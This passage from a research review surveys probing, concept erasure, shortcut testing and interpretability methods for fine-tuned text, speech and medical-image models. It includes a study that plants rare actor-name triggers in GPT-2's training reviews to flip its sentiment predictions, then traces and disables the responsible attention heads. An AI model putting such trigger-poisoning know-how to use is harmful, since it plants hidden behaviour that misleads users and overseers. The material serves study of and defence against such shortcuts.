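| ALBERT | +3.39 | +0.66 | −5.15 | −2.73 |

Much of the information about word order was already present in the words' representations before grammar training, and fine-tuning gathered it into the marker. Fine-tuning improved the probe's score when the probe read the marker, but the gain was at least two thirds smaller when it read the average, and the fine-tuned encoders then did not do significantly better than the pretrained ones. In RoBERTa, the marker's attention, which controls how much it draws on each word, spread over more of the sentence in the last three layers after fine-tuning. It changed much less when fine-tuning used a head that read the average.

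Sentiment training lowered the scores under both methods. To see how much it had changed the encoders, Mosbach and colleagues reattached BERT's and RoBERTa's original heads for predicting hidden words. Both encoders had become worse at predicting them, and sentiment training did more damage than grammar training. Restoring the pretrained last layers showed that most of the damage was there. Information about word order may have faded, like the unused features in Hermann and Lampinen's images, because it contributes little to sentiment. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the information was gone or had only become unreadable to a linear probe.

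In models of brain recordings, the measured effect of fine-tuning also depends on where researchers probe the network. *Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026) studied foundation models for EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. The researchers trained probes after every block of layers in two models, before and after fine-tuning, on four tasks such as telling whether a person's eyes were open. Scores were similar in the early blocks but usually diverged in the middle or later ones, where the fine-tuned models did better. Because the probes predicted the target task rather than an outside attribute, the results show where fine-tuning changed a network but not whether it added unintended information.

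Those probes read an average over each model's representations of the parts of a recording. When Širca and colleagues kept the parts separate, they found task information in earlier blocks of the pretrained models than the averages had suggested. Keeping the parts separate also improved new heads on all five frozen models they tested. Heads of the same size didn't improve as much when given the average repeated to the same length, so the gain came from the detail that averaging destroys. A poor score before fine-tuning can therefore make it look as if fine-tuning created information that it only made easier to read.

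If fine-tuning a news detector raises sentiment accuracy only in the marker, this suggests that training has reorganised the representation. A rise that also appears when a probe reads all the words separately is better evidence that training has changed what the encoder computes about sentiment. If the rise appears only in a detector whose training data linked sentiment to the label, that link is the likely cause.

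### Training against a bias

A detector could encode sentiment more clearly because of its training and still rely on it less. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) showed the same pattern in networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such networks tend to answer yes if the words of the second sentence appear in the same order in the first. For example, "The man near the dog slept" contains "the dog slept" but doesn't imply it.

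The researchers trained networks against this bias with the help of a second, weaker network, which can learn little besides such easy cues. In one method, the loss for each example is

−(1 − p_b)^γ log p_m

where p_m and p_b are the probabilities that the main and the weak network give to the correct label. With γ = 2, an example that the weak network gets right with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, and one to which it gives only 0.1 has a weight of 0.81. Training therefore concentrates on examples where the easy cues mislead.

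To measure how easily a probe could extract the bias, they used description length as well as accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) introduced this measure for probes. It counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to somebody who has the representations, using a probe trained on a growing share of the data. Sending 1,000 evenly divided yes–no labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. If the probe reduces this to 250, the compression is 4. A probe that needs a lot of data to learn an attribute gets a lower compression than one that needs little, even if both end up equally accurate.

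The table gives results for the word-order cue. The last column is accuracy on sentence pairs where the cue suggests yes but the answer is no.

| Network | Probe accuracy (%) | Compression | Accuracy where the cue misleads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 64.9 | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained BERT | 80.9 | 1.9 | – |
| Fine-tuned as usual | 91.3 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Fine-tuned against the bias | 95.1 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

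Ordinary fine-tuning made the cue easier to extract, and the network then followed it almost every time. Training against the bias made the cue even easier to extract, but the network followed it much less often. The probe's score therefore rose whether reliance on the cue grew or shrank.

On another dataset, however, two of the methods improved accuracy on misleading examples without raising the compression for this cue. The correlation between a network's robustness to a bias and how easily that bias could be extracted was positive in six of seven combinations of bias and dataset, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76, and negative in the other. Each correlation covers only six to eight networks, and none would be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level on its own. Stronger evidence comes from varying γ in a single method. As the researchers raised γ from 1 to 4, two word-overlap biases became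 steadily easier to extract. On average, nine general properties of language, such as tense and sentence length, were about as easy to extract after this training as after ordinary fine-tuning, so the training didn't simply make everything easier to extract.

This may be because a network has to detect a misleading cue to correct for it. If "yes" is usually right when the word order matches but wrong in certain constructions, a representation that marks the match helps the head treat those cases differently. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test this explanation, but it would apply equally to a fake-news detector, which might encode anger more clearly either because it treats anger as a sign of falsehood or because it has learned to discount anger.

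*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) again found that most methods of training against a bias made it easier to extract than ordinary fine-tuning did. The exception was the paper's own method, which acts on the representation as well as the predictions and made several biases harder to extract. Reducing a model's reliance on a bias therefore often leads the model to encode it better, but does not have to.

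### The same features with different results

Networks can also perform very differently even when probes find almost no difference between them. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, compared models that search academic texts for passages by the same authors. The models shared a pretrained encoder, training data and loss, and differed only in how they scored the similarity of two passages. One averaged the representations of the words in each passage and compared the averages, while another compared the passages word by word. The averaging model ranked the right passage among its top 20 results 12.1 per cent of the time, and the word-by-word model did so 48.5 per cent of the time.

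The researchers trained linear probes on every layer to predict nine features of style, including word length, punctuation and the frequency of words like "the" and "of". The probes performed almost identically on all the fine-tuned models, and similarly on an off-the-shelf encoder with no training in authorship. The models therefore seem to have learned the style features during pretraining, and the fourfold difference in performance seems to come from how they used those features.

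But even in the word-by-word model, the probes read an average over each passage's words, so they could have missed differences in how individual words encode style, which the better model can use. Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only the features and linear probes they tested, and don't show that the models' full representations are equivalent. Still, a team that probed only for these features would have seen no sign that one model was four times as good as the other. For the same reason, an unchanged probe score for sentiment doesn't show that a news detector still uses sentiment in the same way.

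### Moving features to chosen dimensions

A score can fall because the network has moved information rather than lost it. Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, deliberately caused such a move by training Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, to use 16 of the 3,072 numbers in each representation as flags for five topics. Some of these numbers had to be high when the model's answer required knowledge of dogs, and near zero otherwise. The training did not penalise the model for also keeping this information elsewhere.

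They then probed the original model on all 3,072 numbers and the trained model on the 3,056 without flags.

| Topic | Fall in accuracy (points) | Original model (%) | Trained model, without flags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 18.1 | 77.8 | 59.7 |
| Dogs | 10.3 | 70.2 | 59.9 |
| Animals | 9.8 | 82.0 | 72.2 |
| Food | 9.4 | 84.0 | 74.6 |
| Programming | 4.3 | 97.5 | 93.2 |
| Finance (no flag) | 1.6 | 87.0 | 85.4 |

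Finance is the control topic. It went through the same training without a flag, and its score hardly fell, so general damage from training can't explain the average fall of 10.4 points for the other topics. A single control gives only a rough estimate of how much scores would have changed without flags, and the score for programming did not fall much more than the score for finance. Still, training appears to have partly removed the model's earlier encoding of these topics once the flags made it redundant.

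The model also came to depend on the flags. When the researchers forced on the flags for dogs and animals, the model responded to a request for a funny story with one about a dog. Anyone who probed only the other 3,056 numbers would have concluded that the model was losing information about dogs, but it had concentrated that information in a few places and was using it there. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't assign features to fixed places, but it can shift them between layers or into the marker, so researchers should probe the whole network before concluding that an attribute has faded.

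### Reconstructing the representation from its attributes

The probes described so far each predict one attribute at a time, which makes it hard to separate correlated attributes or compare their importance. Shen and colleagues propose an encoding probe, which does the reverse and predicts the representation from a list of attributes. They fit a regression with all the attributes, then remove one group, fit it again, and compare the unexplained variance, which is the share of the variation in the representation that the regression misses. If removing grammar hardly increases the unexplained variance, grammar adds little beyond the other attributes on the list, even if it is easy to recover from the representation on its own.

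In BERT, removing either grammatical information or word identity increased the unexplained variance, so grammar contributes something that word identity doesn't account for, although word identity contributes more. An ordinary probe for grammatical categories couldn't have separated the two contributions.

The researchers also compared versions of wav2vec2, a pretrained speech model, before and after fine-tuning. In a version fine-tuned to identify speakers, speaker identity accounted for almost everything the regression could explain in the top layers. Removing it from the regression left the unexplained variance close to 1, whereas removing the speech sounds made almost no difference. An ordinary probe could still recover the speech sounds from the same layers well above the baseline. A version fine-tuned to transcribe speech showed the opposite pattern, with speaker identity still recoverable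 but contributing very little. In both cases, the features that the new task didn't need had shrunk to a small part of the representation but could still be recovered.

Researchers could apply the method to a news detector by predicting its representation from sentiment, topic, length and publisher, before and after fine-tuning. If the contribution of sentiment grew more in a detector trained on linked data than in a twin trained without the link, correlated topics or publishers couldn't explain the difference, because the prediction already includes them. A cue left out of the prediction still could. A feature's measured contribution also depends on how many numbers the researchers use to describe it. An encoding probe can't show whether the head uses sentiment, even if sentiment accounts for much of the representation.

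## Interventions on the encoded attribute

Unlike a probe, which only reads a representation, an intervention changes how the classifier encodes an attribute so that researchers can measure the effect on its predictions. In a real network, an attribute such as sentiment is spread across many numbers that also carry other information, so researchers can't remove it by setting one number to zero. Instead, they retrain the network to encode more or less of the attribute, subtract the attribute from a finished representation, or switch off the parts of the network that process it.

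### Varying how strongly a network encodes age

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, retrained chest X-ray classifiers to encode more or less information about patients' age. They wanted to know whether reliance on age made the classifiers unfair, meaning more accurate for some ages than for others. Age is a difficult case because it affects the risk of many diseases, so a classifier may have good reason to use it. The researchers therefore count an effect of age as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. Their test works as follows:

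1. Attach two heads to the same encoder, one for the disease and one for age.
2. Train both, but multiply the gradient from the age head by a chosen factor before it reaches the encoder. A positive factor makes the encoder represent age more clearly. A negative one reverses the gradient, so the encoder learns to make the age head's task harder.
3. Freeze the encoder and train a new layer to predict age. The smaller its average error in years, the more strongly the network encodes age.
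4. Measure how unfair the disease predictions are, and check whether unfairness rises and falls with the encoding of age.

Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks, five with each of 25 factors. They measured unfairness by estimating how steeply the rates of detected cases and false alarms change with age, then averaging the sizes of the two slopes. A value of 0 means no steady change with age, and 0.01 means a change of about 10.5 per cent per decade.

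They also made two altered versions of the data for pleural effusion. For the biased version, they preferentially dropped older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. For the balanced version, they roughly matched the ages of the two groups. The table gives the rank correlation between age error and unfairness. A large error means weak encoding, so a negative correlation means that networks encoding age more strongly were less fair.

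| Data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Rank correlation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | about 0 | 0.116 | 0.218 |

These results are stronger evidence than the similar correlations Yang and colleagues found, because here the researchers changed the encoding deliberately. Possible side effects of scaling the gradient, such as general degradation of the encoder, don't explain the results on their own, because the balanced networks went through the same procedure without any systematic change in fairness. In the biased data, reversing the gradient roughly halved unfairness and lowered overall performance only slightly.

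The ordinary classifiers, trained without an age head, also provide some support for before-and-after testing. A new layer predicted age with an average error of 11.8 years from networks trained on the original data and 9.2 years from networks trained on the biased data. Guessing the average age gives an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained directly on age gives 6.4. A stronger link between age and the label therefore made age easier to recover. Hermann and Lampinen had seen only a slight effect of this kind, and only with very strong links. Some of the difference may come from the patients tested, since the presence of effusion is a clue to age in the biased data, but a rough calculation suggests that this clue would lower the error by less than half a year.

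In the same experiment, a network's age score indicated little about how much the network relied on age. Among networks with an age error between 8.5 and 9.5 years, those trained on balanced data had an average unfairness of 0.0016, a change of 1.6 per cent per decade, while those trained on biased data averaged 0.0384, a change of 47 per cent per decade. A researcher who had only probed these networks would have considered them equivalent. Mendelson and Belinkov likewise found that a text network can encode a cue more clearly while relying on it less.

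In the training data for a classifier of skin conditions, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The classifier encoded age strongly, with an error of 9.6 years, and was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients. Yet varying the encoding of age had no significant effect on fairness (correlation −0.177, p = 0.075). The classifier may miss acne in older patients because it looks different at that age, or because the training data contain too few of them. But a weak shortcut remains possible, since the correlation is not much weaker than the −0.224 that the researchers treated as evidence of a shortcut for effusion.

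Encoding more age information can make a classifier fairer. When networks classified X-rays in the original data as normal or abnormal, those that encoded age more strongly had smaller differences in accuracy between ages. Brown and colleagues suggest that the ordinary classifiers underused age for this task.

They also tested whether classifiers that detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert rely on race. Classifiers tended to be less fair the more easily a new layer could recover race from them (correlation 0.469), and some were fairer than the ordinary classifier without performing worse. Glocker and colleagues had found no strong evidence of a racial shortcut in CheXpert classifiers, but they concentrated on other labels. Reliance on race may therefore depend on the diagnosis, even within the same collection of X-rays.

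### Removing an attribute from the representation

Shortcut testing requires many rounds of training, and the retrained networks are not the one a hospital might want to examine. Amnesic probing, the method of Elazar and colleagues, works on the finished network. A linear probe finds a direction w, of length 1, that predicts the attribute. The researchers then remove each representation's component along that direction:

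x′ = x − (w · x) w

Removing the probe's direction, w, sets every representation to zero along it, so this probe can no longer tell them apart. Another probe may still find the attribute along a different direction, so the researchers train a new one on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does appreciably better than always giving the most common answer. They then feed the cleaned representations into the network's original head. If the predictions get worse, the head may have been using the attribute.

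Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT's word predictions. Before any erasure, BERT was about 94 per cent accurate, because its input included the word it had to predict. The table shows its accuracy (%) after erasing each of four grammatical properties from its 768-dimensional representations, and after removing as many random directions as each erasure removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
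|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

BERT encodes phrase boundaries but apparently does not use them at this point in the network. A probe identifies the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always giving the most common answer, yet erasing this information does not harm BERT's performance. BERT may have used it in earlier layers. Erasing part-of-speech information does much more damage than removing information at random, which suggests that BERT relies on it.

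As a further check, the researchers gave the network the correct labels for the erased property and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech, as it should if erasure had removed only that information. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to only 73.8 per cent, so erasure had also removed other useful information. This is unsurprising, since it removed 738 of the 768 directions.

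### Collateral damage and false alarms

Later work showed how much the results depend on how researchers erase the attribute. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with the original method and two more precise ones. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average of all other classes to the average of that class. LEACE (2023) provably prevents any linear classifier from recovering the attribute. The table gives BERT's word accuracy (%) after erasure of the 45 parts of speech.

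| Method | Directions removed | After erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, original study | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Iterative, repeated | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |

In the repeat, removing random directions did more damage than erasing the attribute, so the original result is not good evidence that BERT uses these parts of speech. The newer methods provide better evidence that it does, because removing 45 random directions has little effect. They also suggest that the attribute accounts for a loss of about 23 to 29 points, not 82. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run of each experiment but say that repeated runs gave similar results.

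Even a precise method can mislead when the attribute and the target label are linked in the probe's training data. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the probe may then use features of the target task, even if the attribute's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Erasure removes whatever features the probe uses, so it can remove target-task features too.

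Erasing an attribute along the direction a probe has learned can harm a detector that never used the attribute. Suppose a representation has one number for how well a post's claims hold up and another for its sentiment, and an invented detector calls a post real if the first number is positive. The correct direction for sentiment is (0, 1), but the probe learns (0.6, 0.8) because true posts in its data tend to be cheerful. Two posts with equally sound claims have the representations (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the detector rightly calls both real. Erasure removes the component along the probe's direction, which changes them to (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). The detector now calls the cheerful post fake, so its accuracy falls and the erasure has made its answers depend on sentiment.

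Kumar and colleagues found such false alarms in practice. They trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of an attribute, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it as a shortcut. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". When the attribute and the label were linked in the data used for erasure, repeated erasure reduced this classifier to guessing. Two tweet classifiers fell below 60 per cent accuracy under the same conditions. Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that all three used the attribute. A comparison with random directions may not reveal the mistake, since a few random directions are unlikely to contain much of the information needed for the target task.

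An intervention can instead remove too little of the attribute. Kumar and colleagues also tested gradient reversal, which Brown and colleagues applied with their negative factors, and found that classifiers often relied on the attribute about as much afterwards as before. Brown and colleagues' networks with the weakest measured encoding of age may likewise have retained some age information that the new layer could not recover.

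Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems with probes that played no part in the interventions. BERT had to choose between verb forms such as "lock" and "locks" after "the boy with the keys". The researchers changed the encoded number of the subject ("boy") and checked whether the number of the nearer noun ("keys") stayed the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, the iterative method scored 0.33 for removing the subject's number and 0.78 for leaving the other noun alone. A method that used the same kind of probes to turn singular into plural, or the reverse, scored 1.00 and 0.72 on the same two measures. It also made BERT, which had been right 98.6 per cent of the time, choose the wrong verb form almost every time.

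Reversing an attribute may work better than deleting it because real texts contain both values. Every English noun is either singular or plural, so a representation without number is unlike any the network has processed. The probes used for checking have not processed such representations either, which may partly explain the low score for removal. A test of a fake-news detector could therefore turn positive representations into negative ones as well as erase sentiment. A detector that relies on sentiment should then change many of its answers, much as detectors did on the swapped split.

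### Telling a shortcut from shared biology

Even a perfectly precise erasure can leave it unclear why a classifier got worse, which matters particularly in medicine. Glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. If a classifier gets worse at detecting glaucoma after age is erased from its representation, it may have been treating old-looking eyes as diseased because most of the glaucoma patients in its data were old. Or it may have lost real signs of glaucoma that resemble signs of ageing. Sharma calls the first explanation a shortcut and the second an overlap, and proposes a test to tell them apart.

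Sharma starts with a simple disease classifier trained on representations from a frozen foundation model. Sharma removes from these representations the direction between the averages for the two sexes and the direction between the averages for patients under 60 and those aged 60 or over, then retrains the classifier on what remains. Because the classifier can adapt, the fall in its AUC measures what it can no longer learn without the erased information, whereas amnesic probing measures the effect of erasure on an unchanged classifier.

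Sharma then pairs each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years, and repeats the procedure on these pairs. Because age and sex barely predict the diagnosis among them, the loss in performance should disappear if it came from a shortcut but persist if age and disease share visible signs.

Removing any two directions can reduce accuracy, so the test includes a shuffled control. Sharma gives each patient the age and sex of another, randomly chosen patient, computes the two directions from these false data, and erases them in the same way. Sharma repeats this with 20 random pairings, since a single one could give an unusual result. The excess drop in accuracy is the drop from erasing the real directions minus the average drop across the 20 shuffles.

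The experiments covered three models on each of four tasks. They used two collections of retinal photographs, PAPILA and ODIR-5K, and chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The table gives the losses in AUC.

| Task | Cost for all patients | Excess after matching on age | Excess after matching on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 0.032 to 0.090 | none | not tested |
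| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 0.008 to 0.022 | up to 0.008 | below 0.001 |
| Enlarged heart, NIH | 0.016 to 0.026 | 0.002 to 0.008 | below 0.001 |
| Pleural effusion, NIH | 0.013 to 0.022 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

Ordinary erasure would have flagged all 12 cases. Matching on age alone left a consistent excess in four of them, which looked like an overlap until matching on sex removed it. Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain all the performance losses.

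How strongly a model encoded age again poorly predicted how much erasing age would reduce the classifier's performance. On PAPILA, a probe explained 65 per cent of the variation in age using features from RETFound, a model trained on retinal photographs, but only 34 per cent using features from the general image model DINOv2. Yet erasing age reduced performance more for the DINOv2 classifier (by 0.090) than for the RETFound classifier (by 0.057).

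### Checking the test with planted answers

Sharma created cases with known answers to find out whether the test could detect an overlap at all. In one, Sharma strengthened the shortcut without changing the disease by choosing younger healthy controls from ODIR-5K, which widened the age gap from 5.3 to 9.3 years. RETFound's ordinary performance loss from erasure rose from 0.030 to 0.058, but the excess after matching on age stayed almost the same, at 0.006 and 0.005, as it should.

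In another case, an overlap was planted by shifting the classifier's representations of diseased patients along the age direction, so that they were encoded as older, whatever their age. For enlarged hearts, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation produced an excess of 0.010, and half a standard deviation produced 0.024. The real excess was below 0.001, so an overlap of this kind and size is unlikely for that condition.

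The test was much less sensitive on the retinal photographs. The same two shifts in RETFound's representations raised the ordinary drop in AUC from 0.022 to 0.081 and 0.125, but the excess reached only 0.004 and 0.007. The retrained classifier had recovered most of the erased signal from other directions that correlate with age. The test also gave false alarms. When Sharma planted labels that depended partly on age but involved no overlap, three of six DINOv2 trials showed an apparent overlap of up to 0.005, though none of the six RETFound trials did. Sharma therefore treats 0.005 AUC as the smallest excess the test can resolve.

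That standard would have missed the smaller planted overlap in the retinal photographs, even though the overlap nearly quadrupled the ordinary drop in performance. So the glaucoma results don't rule out a moderate overlap, although they do show that much of the drop depends on the link between age, sex and diagnosis in the data. PAPILA provides the weakest evidence because it has only 79 matched pairs, too few to match on sex as well.

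Erasure was also incomplete. Linear probes could no longer recover age from the cleaned representations, but a small neural network could. On ODIR-5K, it distinguished patients under 60 from older ones with an AUC of 0.722 before LEACE and 0.721 after. LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so a hospital that trained a nonlinear classifier on these representations could not assume that the age information was gone.

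### Fine-tuning and tests that use only scores

Sharma proposes two tests for an outside auditor who has a classifier's scores but no access to its representations. The first measures how closely the glaucoma score tracks age among eyes without glaucoma. The second compares the AUC on all eyes with the AUC on age-matched eyes. A large drop suggests that age differences between patients account for part of the AUC on all eyes.

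Sharma used both tests to see how fine-tuning the last 4 of RETFound's 24 blocks of layers for glaucoma affects its use of age. The ranges cover three training runs.

| Dataset and training | Glaucoma AUC | Correlation of score with age | Drop in AUC on matched eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA, frozen | 0.826 | 0.259 | 0.042 |
| PAPILA, fine-tuned | 0.827 to 0.837 | 0.465 to 0.499 | 0.097 to 0.111 |
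| ODIR-5K, frozen | 0.827 | 0.107 | 0.012 |
| ODIR-5K, fine-tuned | 0.910 to 0.912 | 0.145 to 0.152 | 0.011 |

On PAPILA, fine-tuning barely changed the AUC for glaucoma, but the glaucoma score tracked age nearly twice as closely in healthy eyes. Like the fake-news experiment, this test scores an attribute directly before and after training. When used to predict whether a healthy patient was 60 or over, the glaucoma score had an AUC of 0.58 before fine-tuning and 0.70 to 0.72 after. The network received no age labels during fine-tuning, and its performance on glaucoma alone would not have revealed the change.

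The "before" score comes from a classifier that had already learned to detect glaucoma, but that classifier uses a layer two thirds of the way through the frozen RETFound, while the fine-tuned network's head uses the last layer. A classifier on the frozen last layer would have been a closer match, and it scored 0.860 on PAPILA, better than any of the fine-tuned networks. The change of layer is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the "before" and "after" scores, because the same change on ODIR-5K came with only a small rise in the correlation with age.

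PAPILA's healthy patients are younger than its glaucoma patients, so an age shortcut would help a classifier there. Erasure supports this explanation, since it lowered the fine-tuned networks' AUC by about 0.04 on all eyes but had no detectable effect on matched ones. But PAPILA is also far smaller than ODIR-5K, with 420 eyes compared with 6,713. Sharma notes that the experiment can't show whether the stronger link between age and glaucoma or the smaller dataset explains the result. Fine-tuning on equally small sets with and without the age gap would distinguish the two explanations.

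A correlation between a classifier's scores and age doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier responds to age itself. An ophthalmologist compared the 10 healthy PAPILA eyes with the highest glaucoma scores from RETFound and the 10 with the lowest, without knowing the scores or the patients' ages. The high-scoring eyes belonged to patients who were 15 years older on average, but the hollow in the optic disc, whose size is a standard sign of glaucoma, was about the same size in both groups. But she rated the image quality as fair or poor for five of the eight high-scoring eyes she could grade, and for none of the nine low-scoring ones. The classifier may be responding to blurred photographs, which could be more common among older patients.

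### Tracing a planted shortcut through a network

Researchers can study a shortcut more precisely if they plant it themselves. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained the language model GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted one actor's name (the "good" actor) into some positive training reviews and another's (the "bad" actor) into some negative ones. They then tested the model on each review with its original actor, the "good" actor and the "bad" actor. This reverses the roles in the fake-news experiment, because here sentiment is the target task and the name is the shortcut.

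The names appeared in only 0.3 per cent of the roughly 25,000 training reviews, but they had a large effect on accuracy (%):

| Reviews | Original actor | Good actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1 | 96.8 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 69.9 | 33.4 | 87.4 |

A misleading name, meaning one associated in training with the opposite sentiment, lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. When the names appeared in 1 per cent of the training reviews, the model misclassified nearly every review with a misleading name, and even 0.1 per cent had a clear effect. At 0.1 per cent, a misleading name still lowered accuracy by 4 points when only 80 per cent of the reviews containing the names had the matching sentiment. A shortcut can therefore be strong even if it is rare, and the model's overall accuracy on ordinary reviews would barely reveal it because most reviews contain neither name.

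To locate the shortcut, the researchers ran the model on a positive review containing the bad actor's name, then on the same review with a neutral name of the same length. They then copied the output of one component from the neutral run into the first run and measured how much the model's preference between the labels changed. A large change means the component helps turn the name into a prediction.

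This procedure, known as path patching, pointed mainly to three attention heads in the last layers. Attention heads, which are different from a classifier's head, carry information from one word's position to another's. The head with by far the largest effect attended more to the bad actor's name than to random names, and passed on information that favoured "negative". A second round of patching traced this information mostly to the model's first feed-forward layer, which processes each word's position separately. Eshuijs and colleagues infer that this layer looks up features of the name, and that the attention heads then carry them to the point where the model predicts a label.

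The researchers tested this explanation by copying only the activity along this path into reviews with random names. This reproduced 57 per cent of the bad actor's effect on positive reviews and 69 per cent on negative ones, so the path accounts for much of the shortcut but not all of it.

Switching off the attention heads cut the average accuracy loss caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original actors changed by less than 1 point. Such a precise intervention does far less collateral damage than removing hundreds of directions. The bad actor's name then lowered accuracy on positive reviews by less than 1 point, but the good actor's name still lowered it on negative reviews by about 11. The method may be harder to apply to sentiment in a news detector, because many words throughout a text express sentiment, whereas an actor's name appears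 in one place.

### Choosing what to intervene on

Like probing and direct scoring, these interventions cover only attributes that somebody has named and, in most cases, labelled. Brown and colleagues needed every patient's age, and erasure needs examples of each value of the attribute. Leaving out an attribute can lead to the wrong conclusion, as when matching on age alone made shortcuts based on sex look like shared biology. Sharma's test would also miss a shortcut based on the hospital or the camera, because it doesn't erase those attributes or match patients on them.

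Eshuijs and colleagues' method, head-based token attribution, can highlight possible shortcuts without anyone having to suspect a particular word in advance. It looks for attention heads that push strongly towards one label, then calculates which words they draw on. On reviews without planted names, it picked out ordinary sentiment words such as "good" but also the rating "4/10", which earlier researchers had identified as a shortcut. A person still has to decide which highlighted words are legitimate evidence. The method can also point to the wrong place when a model combines information from a whole sentence, because the result may be stored at the final full stop, which would then appear to be the most important part of the text.

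## Edited texts, audited datasets and output scores

Probing and erasure require access to a network's representations, but developers of commercial models often provide only the answers. Researchers can still edit a text and see whether the answer changes, or check which cues in a dataset are enough to predict its labels. They can also measure how closely a model's answers follow an attribute across unedited examples, as Sharma did with glaucoma scores and age.

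### Rewriting articles in another tone

Wan and colleagues built a link between sentiment and label into the training data for their swapped split. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) edited only the test articles, so their results are more informative about detectors trained on ordinary news.

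A language model wrote a positive, a negative and a neutral version of each article, with instructions not to change any facts and not to summarise or expand the text. The articles came from two collections, each half fake and half real. PolitiFact has 450 articles, mostly about politics, and GossipCop has 7,916 about celebrities. The most recent fifth of each collection served as the test set, so PolitiFact has only 90 test articles.

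Two of the detectors, RoBERTa (a relative of BERT) and SheepDog, had learned from the original training articles. SheepDog is a RoBERTa detector that its developers also trained on restyled articles so that it would rely less on style. The other two, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, were small language models that answered whether an article was fake or real without any training for the task.

The study reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of articles called fake that are fake, and recall is the share of fake articles that the detector finds. Macro-F1 averages this score with the F1 for real articles. On a balanced test set, random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 50, and labeling every article the same way gives 33.

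Earlier research had associated negative sentiment with fake news, so the researchers first made the real articles negative and the fake ones positive. The table shows macro-F1 before and after these edits.

| Detector | PolitiFact, original | PolitiFact, rewritten | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.3 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 58.0 |
| SheepDog | 89.9 | 78.4 | 77.1 | 70.6 |
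| Llama 3.1, untrained | 72.7 | 67.7 | 54.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, untrained | 58.4 | 53.3 | 46.8 | 41.4 |

RoBERTa's losses of 21.5 and 16.1 points are too large for rewriting alone to explain, since it lowered the accuracy of Wan and colleagues' detectors by five to seven points on average. The smaller losses of four to five points for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret. Rewriting alone could explain them, and this experiment has no control in which the model rewrote the articles without changing their sentiment.

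Some of the rewrites also changed the facts. A misinformation expert compared 30 rewritten articles with their originals, ten in each tone. None of the neutral versions had changed a fact, but three of the negative ones had, mostly because the model altered quotations to make them negative. The real articles were the ones made negative, so some of them may no longer have been accurate, and labelling those "fake" would not clearly be wrong. With only ten articles per tone, the true share of negative articles with changed facts could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

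### Neutral and emotional news

The researchers then had the untrained Llama model classify every test article in all three tones and counted how often its answers changed. The counts give the following percentages of articles it called fake.

| Version | PolitiFact, real | PolitiFact, fake | GossipCop, real | GossipCop, fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 49 | 20 | 34 |
| Positive | 27 | 56 | 51 | 55 |
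| Negative | 29 | 67 | 54 | 64 |
| Neutral | 11 | 36 | 20 | 25 |

Llama called articles fake much more often when they were emotional, whether positive or negative, which is a milder form of the bias in the invented detector that called every emotional text fake. A benchmark of only positive and negative texts would barely have detected this. If "fake" counts as "negative", Llama sorts the positive and negative versions correctly only 53 per cent of the time in both collections. If "fake" counts as "emotional" and "real" as "neutral", with the two groups weighted equally, it scores 61 per cent on PolitiFact and 67 per cent on GossipCop.

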